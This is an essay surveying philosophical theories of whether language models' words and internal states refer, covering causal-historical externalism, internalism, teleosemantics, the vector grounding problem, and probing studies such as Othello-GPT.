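Ostertag considers several repairs to naive externalism, but each faces an objection. One repair is to say that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but chemists in the presence of water are also in the presence of oxygen. Another is to say that chemists apply "water" to pure samples of H2O and never to pure samples of oxygen. Yet chemists also ask for a glass of water without expecting it to be pure. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept different liquids from one doing an isotope-sensitive study. Explaining how the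 rest of us defer to exactly the right uses would require bringing back the beliefs and abilities that naive externalism left out.

This is close to the qua problem, and it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. People do refer to water and not to oxygen, so something besides contact must have fixed the reference, perhaps the category that early speakers had in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that a model doesn't have to fix it again, because the word already refers to water by the time it reaches the training data, and the model inherits a history of people talking about water. Ostertag's argument shows that causal contact is not a complete theory of reference, but not that a borrower fails to inherit a reference that others have fixed.

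Ostertag's better argument is about how reference is inherited. Kripke required anyone who receives a name to intend to keep its reference, and Ostertag argues that a mere causal link between a body of text and an output can't replace that intention. He accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if inheriting a name's reference doesn't require them, then their outputs could in principle refer. He doubts that either is the case.

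### Words that nobody baptised

Internalists about meaning object earlier in the argument, to its first three premises. They hold that a word's meaning lies mainly in structures inside the speaker's mind, and they doubt that words themselves stand for things in the world. Their objection does not depend on anything specific to machines.

Baggio and Murphy (2024) present *On the referential capacity of language models* as an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen. They accept Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for a narrow class of expressions, but dispute the generalization from those expressions to reference as a whole. They make the same objection to other externalist accounts of language models.

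The step from words that refer to sentences that are meaningful is risky because nobody introduced "every" or "must" by pointing at something and naming it, as somebody once gave one man the name "Peano". A sentence such as "Every rash must heal before you swim" depends on those words, and an unbroken chain from "rash" to rashes wouldn't explain what the whole sentence means. Externalists can answer that they never offered a theory of "every", and that a model whose names and kind words refer is already more than a parrot. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than that the model's sentences are meaningful.

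Internalism doesn't much help a sceptic about machines, either. If human words don't stand for things in the world, a model is no different from its users when its words don't. We then have to compare what goes on inside a person with what goes on inside a network.

### Whether a borrower must intend anything

Mallory, a philosopher whom Koch discusses, objects that a chatbot doesn't intentionally repeat anything, so no intention of the kind Kripke required connects its output to its training data.

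Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to conform to the community's use. Requiring an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs would be wrong, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. Requiring an explicit thought about reference would rule out small children, who don't have such thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have the implicit intention, but warn against requiring more of a machine than of a child. They note that models may learn to represent what writers intend, because this helps predict the writers' words. A sceptic will say that a model could represent other people's intentions without having any of its own.

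They also imagine Izzy, isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use the screen competently and eventually sends the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that he has referred to Peano. If so, isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and readers will assume that he intends something by his messages, so the example is less useful against Mallory.

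Koch defends the harder claim that a system with no mental states at all can refer. He distinguishes between borrowing a name and using it later. People mostly use names automatically. Koch argues that once a speaker has borrowed a name, its reference stays the same unless she forms an intention to change it, which a system without intentions will never do. When she first borrows the name, something has to ensure that her use will continue that of other speakers. An intention does this in people, while in a language model the design does it, because engineers build and train the system to use words as the training texts use them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, and Koch thinks a system in which such cases cannot arise doesn't need it. He adds that engineers could build a system to depart from human usage, so his conclusion applies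 to current models, not to machines in general.

"Cannot arise" is a little strong, because someone can tell a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, and the chatbot will use the name. Koch allows that a chatbot might pick up a name from a user, but since conversations aren't added to most models' training data, the borrowing would last only as long as the chat. This exception seems harmless, because the chatbot is still following somebody's practice.

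A more serious worry is that training by prediction rewards matching the pattern of words, whatever the words refer to. It would work just as well on a library of novels about places that don't exist. Koch could answer that an intention to conform to others' usage doesn't depend on what the words refer to either. Luke merely intends to use "Peano" as others do, and the name's history determines whom he refers to. But Luke also intends to talk about somebody, and it is hard to find anything corresponding to that intention in token prediction. The dispute depends on whether a link in the chain needs something directed at reference, or only a reliable way of conforming to people who refer. Kripke had no reason to choose between them, because in people the two normally occur together.

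Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks that Koch has overlooked implicit intentions, the kind that guide most of our walking, eating and talking. If a woman who had often used the name "Obama" sincerely told us that she had never intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had been referring to Obama, even though she had not intended to use the name differently.

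Green reaches a conclusion like Koch's, but he uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. If Green utters the Swahili sentence for "the dog barks" without knowing what it means, his word for dogs still refers to dogs. Dust that settled into the same shape on a countertop would not contain any words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. His argument has an advantage over Koch's because it covers "every" and "must" as well as "Peano".

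But English and Twin English have the same grammar, so something else must determine which of the two a model is producing. The obvious candidate is the history of the model's words. Green may therefore need part of the causal theory he hoped to do without. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach in a reply to Green.

### The text and the model

Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch all limit their claim to the words a model produces. Philosophers distinguish what a word refers to in a language from what a speaker uses it to refer to on some occasion, and the two can differ. Green's neighbour points at a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful". Her word refers to deerhounds, but she is referring to the wolfhound. So even if the word "rash" in a chatbot's summary refers to rashes, it doesn't follow that the chatbot itself refers to anything.

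For the dermatologist, the claim about words may be enough. If the words refer, "the rash has spread to her thigh" is true or false, and he can be right or wrong to rely on it. The words in a printed leaflet about rashes refer too, though nobody supposes the leaflet thinks about rashes. But Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that we take a book's sentences to mean something because a human author wrote them, whereas a model produces new sentences without an author's intentions.

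Perhaps a language model's words refer because its designers intended them to. Sceptics think any meaning in a model's output comes from the reader. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, likens this view to the way Daniel Webster saw a rock formation, the Old Man of the Mountain, as God's sculpture with a message for humanity. Against Koch, Wheeler denies that a model's use of names connects to human chains of communication, but he holds that its outputs can be meaningful and true or false. His subtitle mentions "design intention" and "derivative reference". A thermometer may be a fair comparison, since its reading is about temperature partly because its makers meant it to be.

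Koch is inclined to think that a model, if it refers at all, always refers to whatever its words refer to. A sceptic can use this claim to argue that a model isn't a speaker, because a speaker must be able to mean one thing and say another. Suppose a chatbot's summary describes hives in every detail but calls them eczema. A reader who thinks "it meant hives" is treating the chatbot as having referred to something other than what its word stands for, while one who thinks only that the word is wrong is treating it more like a misprinted leaflet. The summary fits both readings, so defending the first would require evidence about how the chatbot produced it.

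### A text predictor and a triage chatbot

The arguments so far concern words, and one could accept all of them without thinking that a model has any concepts. As Mandelkern and Linzen mention, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. He was asking whether either could have the concepts needed to understand a sentence such as "I have a rash".

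Butlin's negative argument depends on what a system is for. A system needs to represent whatever it must keep track of to do its job. A pure text predictor's job is to continue text, which requires information about words and which words tend to follow them. It can therefore represent the word "skin" without having to represent skin itself.

Butlin's example of a predictor was OpenAI's GPT-3, a then-new network with 175 billion parameters. It answered 64.3 per cent of the questions correctly on one trivia test, but he thought there was a better explanation for this than knowledge of the world. GPT-3 might name Richard as the king of England before John only because sentences in which Richard comes before John are common. One would expect it to repeat common misconceptions too. People could also use GPT-3 for practical tasks, but he didn't count these as its proper function, meaning what its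 makers shaped it to do, because using a thing for a task doesn't make that task its proper function.

A chatbot designed for medical triage has a different job. It succeeds if it diagnoses the patient correctly and gives advice that suits her condition. To do this, it will probably need to build a record of her symptoms, and that record has to be accurate about her skin. To count as having concepts, the chatbot must also be able to recombine what it represents. For example, if it can represent a red calf and a swollen ankle, it should also be able to represent a swollen calf and a red ankle.

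That gives the chatbot some way to represent rashes, but not yet its users' concept. To explain how it could share that concept, Butlin appeals to deference, as Burge did for the patient with arthritis. Suppose the chatbot has stored the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and calls a marker-pen mark a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it changes how it uses the word. If being willing to accept correction lets a person with a hazy idea of tattoos share everyone's concept, Butlin sees no reason why it shouldn't do the same for a chatbot. Its lack of any experience of skin would then be another form of incomplete understanding.

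### Models that developers train further

Butlin's verdict on GPT-3 is now mostly of historical interest, because few people use a system trained only to continue text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes systems that act through tools and adapt to the results. Such a system consists of a language model and a "harness", a program that calls the tools and passes the results back to the model.

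One premise is that a system represents what it must track to do its job. This doesn't depend on the technology, and philosophers can still accept or reject it. Another premise is that a pure predictor has only linguistic jobs. If that was ever right, it is still right about a network that has been through only the first stage of training, but we can no longer learn much from it about the products that patients use.

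Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holds that the later training mainly controls the output and leaves a model's core semantic capacities largely as they were, since earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it, though he notes that others disagree. Butlin's argument, however, depends on the task for which training shaped the network, even if the internal change is small. Developers who reward a model when a dermatologist later confirms its diagnosis are selecting for accuracy about skin, while those who reward it when raters like the tone of its answer are selecting for a tone that raters like. Ordinary training to be helpful and honest probably includes some of each, and the proportion is an empirical question about a particular model.

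The objection that these systems know the world only through descriptions is weaker when they process images. Whether a model classifies a photograph of skin correctly depends on what is on the patient's leg. Tools can have a similar effect. A system that books a biopsy, reads the result and revises its advice will do better if it tracks the disease as well as the conversation.

Yet today's triage chatbots may fit Butlin's positive argument less well than the one he imagined. A clinic might take a general-purpose model and add a page of instructions telling it to ask about symptoms. The model's makers never shaped it for triage, so by Butlin's standard triage looks like a use somebody has found for it, as with the dictionary and the door. But the clinic did design the whole system for triage, including the instructions and the surrounding software. Whether the chatbot has a medical function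 then depends on whether "the chatbot" means the model or the whole system.

Chatbots also complicate deference. A chatbot that accepts a correction about "tattoo" may use the word properly for the rest of the conversation and then make the same mistake with the next patient, unless its developers have given it a memory or retrain it. A person who did that would seem to be humouring us. But the chatbot would presumably accept the same correction every time, and Butlin requires only a disposition to follow expert use. Burge had little reason to consider whether deference requires remembering the correction.

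### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that human use can connect a model's words to things, but thinks this leaves out how the connection guides what the model does. He blames this omission on the habit of describing reference as a word "hooking onto" an object. We can't look inside another speaker and find such a link, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris because she can answer questions about the city, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept correction and carry on the conversation.

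Rhee proposes a referential profile in place of the hook. A profile is an organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction through which a speaker's use of a word can pick out one thing. People's profiles differ, and one person uses different parts of hers on different occasions. "Paris" may bring to mind the capital of France in a geography lesson and the Louvre in a conversation about art. To communicate, people need only enough overlap between their profiles to keep to the same topic and correct one another.

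A model has no memories of Paris, but people's profiles leave traces in what they write. Rhee argues that training turns these traces into stable numerical relations inside the network. To continue "The Louvre is located in" and "Paris, Texas, is" correctly, the model has to draw on different sets of relations. Rhee calls the result derivative reference and doesn't claim that it amounts to human reference or understanding. He regards findings about features inside networks, such as those that respond to particular people or places, as indirect evidence for it.

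The proposal describes fairly well how people judge that someone is referring and what a model would need to stay on a topic, but it is less convincing as an account of what reference is. Luke has almost no profile for "Peano", and the little he has fits Gödel, yet he refers to Peano. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth have matching profiles for "water" but refer to different liquids. Rhee can accept both cases because he keeps the historical chain and adds profiles to it, but then the chain determines which man or liquid the word refers to. A profile looks more like a conception, or at least the part of one that shows in conversation, and a model could share much of that with its users whether or not its words refer.

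## Reference fixed by information and function

Brain states can seem to be about things even though nobody has baptised them. For example, certain cells in a frog's visual system become active when a fly passes, and their activity seems to be about something in front of the frog, although frogs have no community of speakers who could have settled what it stands for. The states inside a network are in a similar position, because people supplied a language model's words but not the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. To explain how such states could refer, philosophers have looked at what causes them and at what they are for. Butlin's argument about triage chatbots took the second approach.

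### Carrying information

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, so where there is smoke there is usually fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a similar example from the brain, where the activity of cells in the visual area V1 correlates with edges in the scene. On the simplest informational theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The American philosopher Fred Dretske set a strict standard in 1981, on which a signal carries the information that a cow is present only if, given the signal, a cow is certain to be present.

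The theory explains reference without assuming that anything already has a meaning, and it applies to frogs, people and networks alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes two difficulties with it that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. The first is that brain activity has many causes. When a dog causes some activity in the brain, so do the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina, and the theory has to explain why the activity represents the dog and not the light. The second, more serious difficulty is accounting for errors. If a horse in poor light causes the same activity, the activity correlates with both dogs and badly lit horses. The theory then implies that the activity represents "dog or badly lit horse", so applying it to the horse was not a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

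An image classifier shows how it arises. Suppose a farm trains a network to recognise cows, using photographs in which nearly all the cows are standing on grass. Someone then tests the network on new photographs and records when its "cow unit" fires, meaning that its activation passes a threshold. The figures below are invented, and the unit never fires for any scene not shown there.

| Scene | Photographs | Times the unit fires | Rate |
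|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Grass alone | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The unit fires for 981 photographs, and 961 of them (98 per cent) contain a cow. If the unit represents cows, the other 20 firings are mistakes. But all 981 photographs contain a cow *or* some grass. If a state represents whatever it correlates with most reliably, this one represents "cow or grass" and has made no mistakes. Dretske's strict standard leads to the same conclusion, since only "cow or grass" is certain when the unit fires. Adding alternatives to a description can never reduce the number of firings it fits, so the theory favours the widest description available.

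Counting the times the unit failed to fire doesn't settle which reading is correct either. On the "cow" reading, the unit made 59 errors, because it missed 39 cows and fired for 20 empty fields. On the "cow or grass" reading it made 69, because it missed the same 39 cows and 30 empty fields. That seems to favour "cow". But if the unit had fired for 30 of the empty fields instead of 20, the totals would have been reversed, and the same method would have favoured "cow or grass". We would rather say that the unit had become worse at detecting cows, but the firing rates give us no grounds for that.

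Dretske first suggested that a state represents whatever it correlated with during the period of learning, and that any later departure from that correlation is an error. Fodor replied that it also matters what *would* have triggered the state during that period. The farm's training photographs may have included no empty fields, but if they had, the unit might well have fired for some of them.

Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct responses and not the other way round. On this view, empty fields trigger the unit only because cows do, but cows would trigger it even if empty fields never did. This may work for a person who mistakes a distant bush for a cow, but it is doubtful for the classifier, which may have learned to respond to the texture of grass. Some cows would then trigger the unit only because they are standing on grass.

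### What a state is for

A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. Functions, unlike correlations, therefore allow for failure. Theories that explain representation by function are called teleosemantic. The best known come from Dretske's later work and from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan.

Dretske proposed in 1988 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires that function when a system comes to use it to control behavior *because* it indicates that thing. Millikan focuses more on the parts of a system that use a state, which she calls its consumers. In her view, a state represents whatever has to be the case for its consumers to succeed in the way that explains why they exist.

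The choice affects what we say a frog's cells represent. These cells fire at any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. On Millikan's view, the cells represent food because the tongue and stomach that act on their signal need food, so the cells misrepresent the pellet. The philosopher Karen Neander held that they represent something small, dark and moving, because that is what natural selection shaped them to respond to. On her view, the cells represent the pellet correctly, even though it isn't food.

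Suppose the farm connects its cow unit to a machine that drops hay. Hay dropped on an empty field is wasted, so the machine serves its purpose only if a cow is there. The unit is therefore wrong whenever it fires for grass alone, however often that happens.

The classifier's training may give the same result. People labelled each training photograph, and when the unit fired for a photograph labelled "no cow", the algorithm adjusted the parameters to make that less likely. This selected for cows over grass only if some photographs showed one without the other. If every cow stood on grass and every field had a cow in it, a unit that responded to grass would have done just as well. We would then have to appeal to the hay machine, or to what the farmer wanted, or admit that there is no fact about which of the two the unit represents.

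Shea developed his own version in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He begins with a task, which is an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that has been stabilised by evolution, learning or its contribution to the system's survival. A state represents a condition if the system exploits the relation between the two to perform the task. Smoke correlates with fire, but it represents fire only for a system that uses this correlation, such as an animal that flees when it smells smoke. The relation can also be structural, like the correspondence between distances on a map and distances on the ground.

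A state that correlates with one thing usually correlates with many others, and Shea chooses the correlation that most directly explains how the system succeeds. The cow unit correlates with cows, with grass and with the brightness of certain pixels. Cows eat the hay, so the presence of a cow explains why the hay wasn't wasted. The unit's correlations with grass and pixel brightness help only because those things correlate with cows.

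Shea designed this theory for subpersonal states, such as activity in the visual system, which play a role in how a mind works but aren't anyone's thoughts. In his later book on concepts, Shea says it is premature to attempt a theory of content for concepts before it is clearer how conceptual thought works, and that the connection between concepts and consciousness makes the problem much harder. Anyone who uses the theory to decide whether a chatbot has a concept of a rash therefore goes further than Shea has.

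### Swampman

If function depends on history, something without a history represents nothing. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This Swampman walks off and behaves just as the man would have. No evolution or learning shaped any part of him, so on a strict teleosemantic theory he has no thoughts about anything. Many people take this as a reason to reject the theory, since a Swampman who asks for coffee seems to want some.

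According to Landau and Keren, Shea grants that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content, but thinks this changes once Swampman interacts with his surroundings. Swampman's states begin to represent as he learns from feedback and some of his responses stabilise because they succeed. Landau and Keren find this useful for thinking about machines, because it makes learning and design possible sources of content alongside biological evolution. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, traces a language model's purposes back to the training algorithm, then to the humans who made the algorithm, and then to evolution, but says the theory need not include that ancestry.

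A close equivalent for networks would be a failing disk that, by coincidence, scrambled a file into exactly the parameters of the farm's classifier. The accidental network would sort photographs as well as the original, but its cow unit would not yet represent cows. An ordinary copy's unit would represent cows, because its parameters have their values as a result of the training. Shea's answer seems to help the accidental network less than it helps Swampman, because most networks stop learning when their developers release them. A network that no longer learns could acquire a function only in some other way, perhaps because the farmer keeps it for finding cows.

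### Different codes, same referent

On this theory, two systems can refer to the same thing without sharing any internal code. A second farm could control its hay machine with a network that uses ground sensors, instead of cameras, to pick up the vibration of hooves. The two networks may differ in size and have no units that resemble each other. But the presence of a cow explains why each machine succeeds, so each has a state that refers to cows. This holds even if the networks make different mistakes, as when empty fields cause false detections in the first and a passing horse, probably, causes one in the second.

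Systems that behave alike can also refer to different things. Suppose a land surveyor trains a classifier on the first farm's photographs, using labels for pasture instead of cows. If cows and pasture always appear together there, the pasture classifier and the cow classifier may fire for exactly the same photographs for years. Someone who saw only their output on the farm would never discover that one has a unit for cows and the other a unit for pasture. A photograph of a cow on a beach might distinguish them if they had learned to respond to different features. If they happened to have learned the same parameters, no photograph would, and only their training history could show which was which. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth differed in much the same way.

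The theory covers only what a state refers to, so it does not imply that the states of the camera network and the vibration network are the same concept, or even similar concepts.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who looks up one string of unfamiliar characters and finds another. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that a language model computes with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but that this does not obviously solve the problem. They call the language model's version the vector grounding problem.

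Part of the trouble is that researchers use "grounding" for several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, such as "rash" to rashes.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as the look of red skin or the movement of scratching.
- Relational grounding connects it to representations of other words, such as "skin" and "itch".
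- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other, as when the dermatologist asks which leg the patient means.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as a medical database.

They consider referential grounding basic because the other four connect representations only to more representations. A mental image can help ground the word "rash" only if the image itself represents a rash. Database entries and the thoughts of speakers trying to understand each other must also be about something. Indefinitely many networks of related words could be equally coherent, so coherence alone can't explain why one of them fits our world.

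Harnad thought that connecting symbols to the senses would solve his problem, so Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on implant recordings of everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth. The network learns to predict the next few seconds of each recording. Its representations of words would have rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be predicting recordings from recordings, much as a language model predicts text from text. They admit that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

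The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The informational relation is the easier condition to meet. What people write about rashes carries information about rashes, and a network that learns from that text can carry it too. Most people's knowledge of quarks and ancient cities is similarly indirect.

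Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the history mainly from the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's answers. In a common method, workers rank several answers to the same prompt by norms such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the model to score higher by those predictions. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so if internal states survive this process because they help produce true answers, carrying the relevant information becomes their function. The model doesn't always have to be right, just as prey animals' alarm is about predators even though they often react to predators that aren't there.

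They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some domains. They agree with Butlin that a text predictor's immediate, or proximate, function is linguistic, but think it may also have an ultimate function that concerns the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A network could memorise descriptions, but tracking the situations they describe takes fewer parameters, so training will tend to favour states that track situations. The 2023 version adds a third possible source. A prompt with a few examples of a task can set a standard of success for the length of a conversation, although it is debatable whether anything so brief counts as a history of selection.

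On this account, a camera or a robotic body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A network that receives images may have learned only about patterns of pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a separately built robot gains nothing from the robot's movements. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, differently. Developers train these models on images, language and movements together, so at least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

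### Rashes, or what people believe about rashes?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts the teleosemantic framework but argues that language models lack the selection history it requires. On this argument, text prediction selects for states that represent which words occur together, and later training redirects those states to the beliefs people express when they write texts and judge answers.

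The objection is good because the workers who rank answers usually can't check them against the world. If they all have the same false belief about the cause of eczema, a model that repeats it will score higher than one that corrects it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that selection often works through intermediaries. The frog's cells respond to light from the fly, but few people think the cells represent light. When the workers are right, it is mostly because of the facts, so the facts help explain why true answers scored higher.

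Whether the reply succeeds depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to earn a high ranking, the workers' beliefs explain the model's success most directly, so by Shea's standard the model represents those beliefs. If the task is to give patients advice that helps them, the state of their skin explains the model's success better. As with cows and grass, rashes and beliefs about rashes nearly always occur together. Some training separates them, for instance when developers reward only the diagnoses that a biopsy later confirms.

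A whole model may also have a function that no state inside it has. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the training of language models meets the teleosemantic requirement of selection. But as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out, a teleosemantic theory needs functions directed at particular things in the world, and representations that help to fulfil them. A general reward for accuracy might give a model the function of being accurate without giving any one state the function of tracking rashes. Showing that a state has that function requires finding the state and working out what it contributes.

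Other critics think no such finding could be enough. One reader of the blog post asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers also tune the controller's internal states until those states guide a process successfully. Another replied that causal relations can't capture what it is for a thought to be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept the comparison with a controller. They claim only that some internal states have content, which they say doesn't entail having a mind or understanding anything.

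The blog post ends with the most important qualification for comparing people with machines. A model's states might have content that doesn't line up with human concepts, because its training favoured different distinctions. For example, a chatbot might have a state that carries information about skin, and has the function of doing so, but groups rashes with sunburn and bruises. The state would be grounded, but it wouldn't refer to the same thing as "rash".

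### Probes and interventions

The functional account suggests looking inside a network for states that carry information about something and that the network uses because they carry that information. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working standard that many neuroscientists apply. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

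Researchers check the first part with a probe, which is a small separate program. They run a trained network on many inputs without altering its parameters, record the activations in one layer, and label each recording with a fact about the input, such as whether a photograph shows a cow. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations, and test it on recordings not used in training. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about cows, though the network itself may not use that information.

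The researchers test the second part with an intervention. They keep the photograph the same, change the activations from the pattern for "no cow" to the pattern for "cow", and see whether the rest of the network responds as though a cow were there.

### A network that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so someone reading a list of moves has to work through it to know how the board looks.

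*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. The network learned to produce moves that were legal in the current position. It might have done this by using superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow others, or by keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty, and the probes succeeded. When they altered the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

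Their probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have been computing part of the board state rather than just reading it from Othello-GPT's activations. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, were enough if they looked for a different distinction. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and its activations encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, which the researchers hadn't expected. When Nanda and colleagues changed the activations to switch a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed accordingly. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as evidence that training gave certain directions in the activation space the function of tracking the board.

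Training a separate probe for each square doesn't directly show whether the network has the squares in the right arrangement. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues tried to address this by plotting their probes in three dimensions, which suggested a meaningful layout but couldn't measure how meaningful it was. The 2025 study trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and used a different method, which it presents as more direct. Its results also supported the hypothesis that the models represent the board internally.

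Interventions also need careful interpretation, because a weak result from one edit doesn't show that the network ignores the information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) distinguishes reading a state from controlling it. In Othello-GPT, editing the network's representation of the board in one layer changed the predicted moves somewhat, but repeating the edit in several layers had a larger effect. The network gradually builds this representation, and uses it, across many layers, so later layers may still be working from the original moves after someone edits an earlier one.

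*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares Othello networks with networks for a simulated environment called Rayworld. Rayworld networks normally read and predict frames as lists of numbers, whereas Othello networks read moves as tokens. To test whether this mattered, the researchers retrained a Rayworld network to read and predict frames as tokens. Every trained probe scored within 0.013 of its earlier result, so the form of the input and output barely affected what the probes could decode. This fits the idea that very different codes can carry the same information.

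### How much a probe's success shows

A probe can be accurate without showing much about what a network represents. In Othello, discs never leave the board, so the list of moves is enough to tell which squares are empty, without working out which discs have changed colour. A probe that identifies empty squares is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks the state of the game, and a probe that correctly identifies the discs' colours is better evidence.

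Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this idea precise. The floor is how well one could predict the fact from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well one could predict it from the whole input. A probe's score should be read against both:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on small networks that learn to combine the results of several scientific studies, probing them for the total weight that the studies deserve. On unfamiliar data, the probe's score, the proportion of the variation it could predict, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82 per cent on the unfamiliar data. The new data contained less information to represent, and the networks represented about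 the same share of it, so the lower score doesn't show that their representation had got worse.

Garg also reexamined four influential studies of language models, including the work on Othello, by comparing their results with a baseline computed from the input text. Some of the studies' claims hold up, but the text largely explains the results behind others. Garg says the method can't replace an intervention because it doesn't test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

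Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a state because its signal is weak. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to output two features of its input with perfect accuracy, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over half the variation in the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A researcher who looked only for the largest patterns would have missed the hard feature.

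### The board or the list of moves

Passing both tests doesn't settle what a state represents. The cow unit would pass as a representation of cows, since a probe could decode cows from it and switching it on would bring down the hay. It would pass equally well as a representation of "cow or grass". An intervention shows that the network uses a state, but it can't distinguish between two descriptions of the state that predict the same effects. To choose between them, researchers need inputs on which the descriptions differ, or they need to know what the training selected for.

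In Othello, no input can separate the board from the text in this way. The list of moves completely determines the board, so a state that carries information about the board also carries information about a complicated property of the list. A sceptic can say that Othello-GPT represents only that property. But "whose disc is on this square" explains in a few words why the network's predictions succeed, whereas the property of the list is hard even to state without mentioning a board. That is a fair reason to prefer the board, though it comes from what makes a good explanation, not from a probe or an intervention. The board is also abstract, since Li and colleagues took most of their games from a program that chose legal moves at random, without a physical board.

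*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines the general form of this worry, which it calls the text-boundedness of language models. A correspondence between a model's internal states and some part of the world gives those states content about the world only if it plays the right role in how the model performs its tasks. The paper treats it as a serious empirical possibility that correspondences play this role in models that have only processed text.

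Rashes are a harder case than Othello because no rulebook connects sentences about them to skin, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect text prediction alone to supply worldly functions only in limited domains. But rashes are useful to an experimenter because people are sometimes wrong about them. Someone who had found a chatbot's "rash" state could test whether it follows what most people write about rashes or what is true of them in cases where the two differ. A state that followed the truth would be hard to explain as a record of what most people say, although the model might have learned the truth from a better-informed minority.

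## Reference fixed by the best interpretation

We make better sense of Othello-GPT by saying that its states stand for discs on squares than by saying that they stand for a complicated property of a list of moves. According to interpretivism, a thinker's words and thoughts refer to whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to them, and there is nothing more to reference than that. The interpretation has to make sense of everything she says, believes and wants at once. This view seems well suited to comparing people with machines, because an interpreter doesn't need to share the senses, internal code or history of whatever she interprets. A problem for the view is that many interpretations may be equally good.

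### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how she would test it. When a rabbit of a different colour appears, she asks "Gavagai?" and the man assents. When she asks again about an owl, he dissents. Quine held that observable behaviour of this kind is all there is to what the man means.

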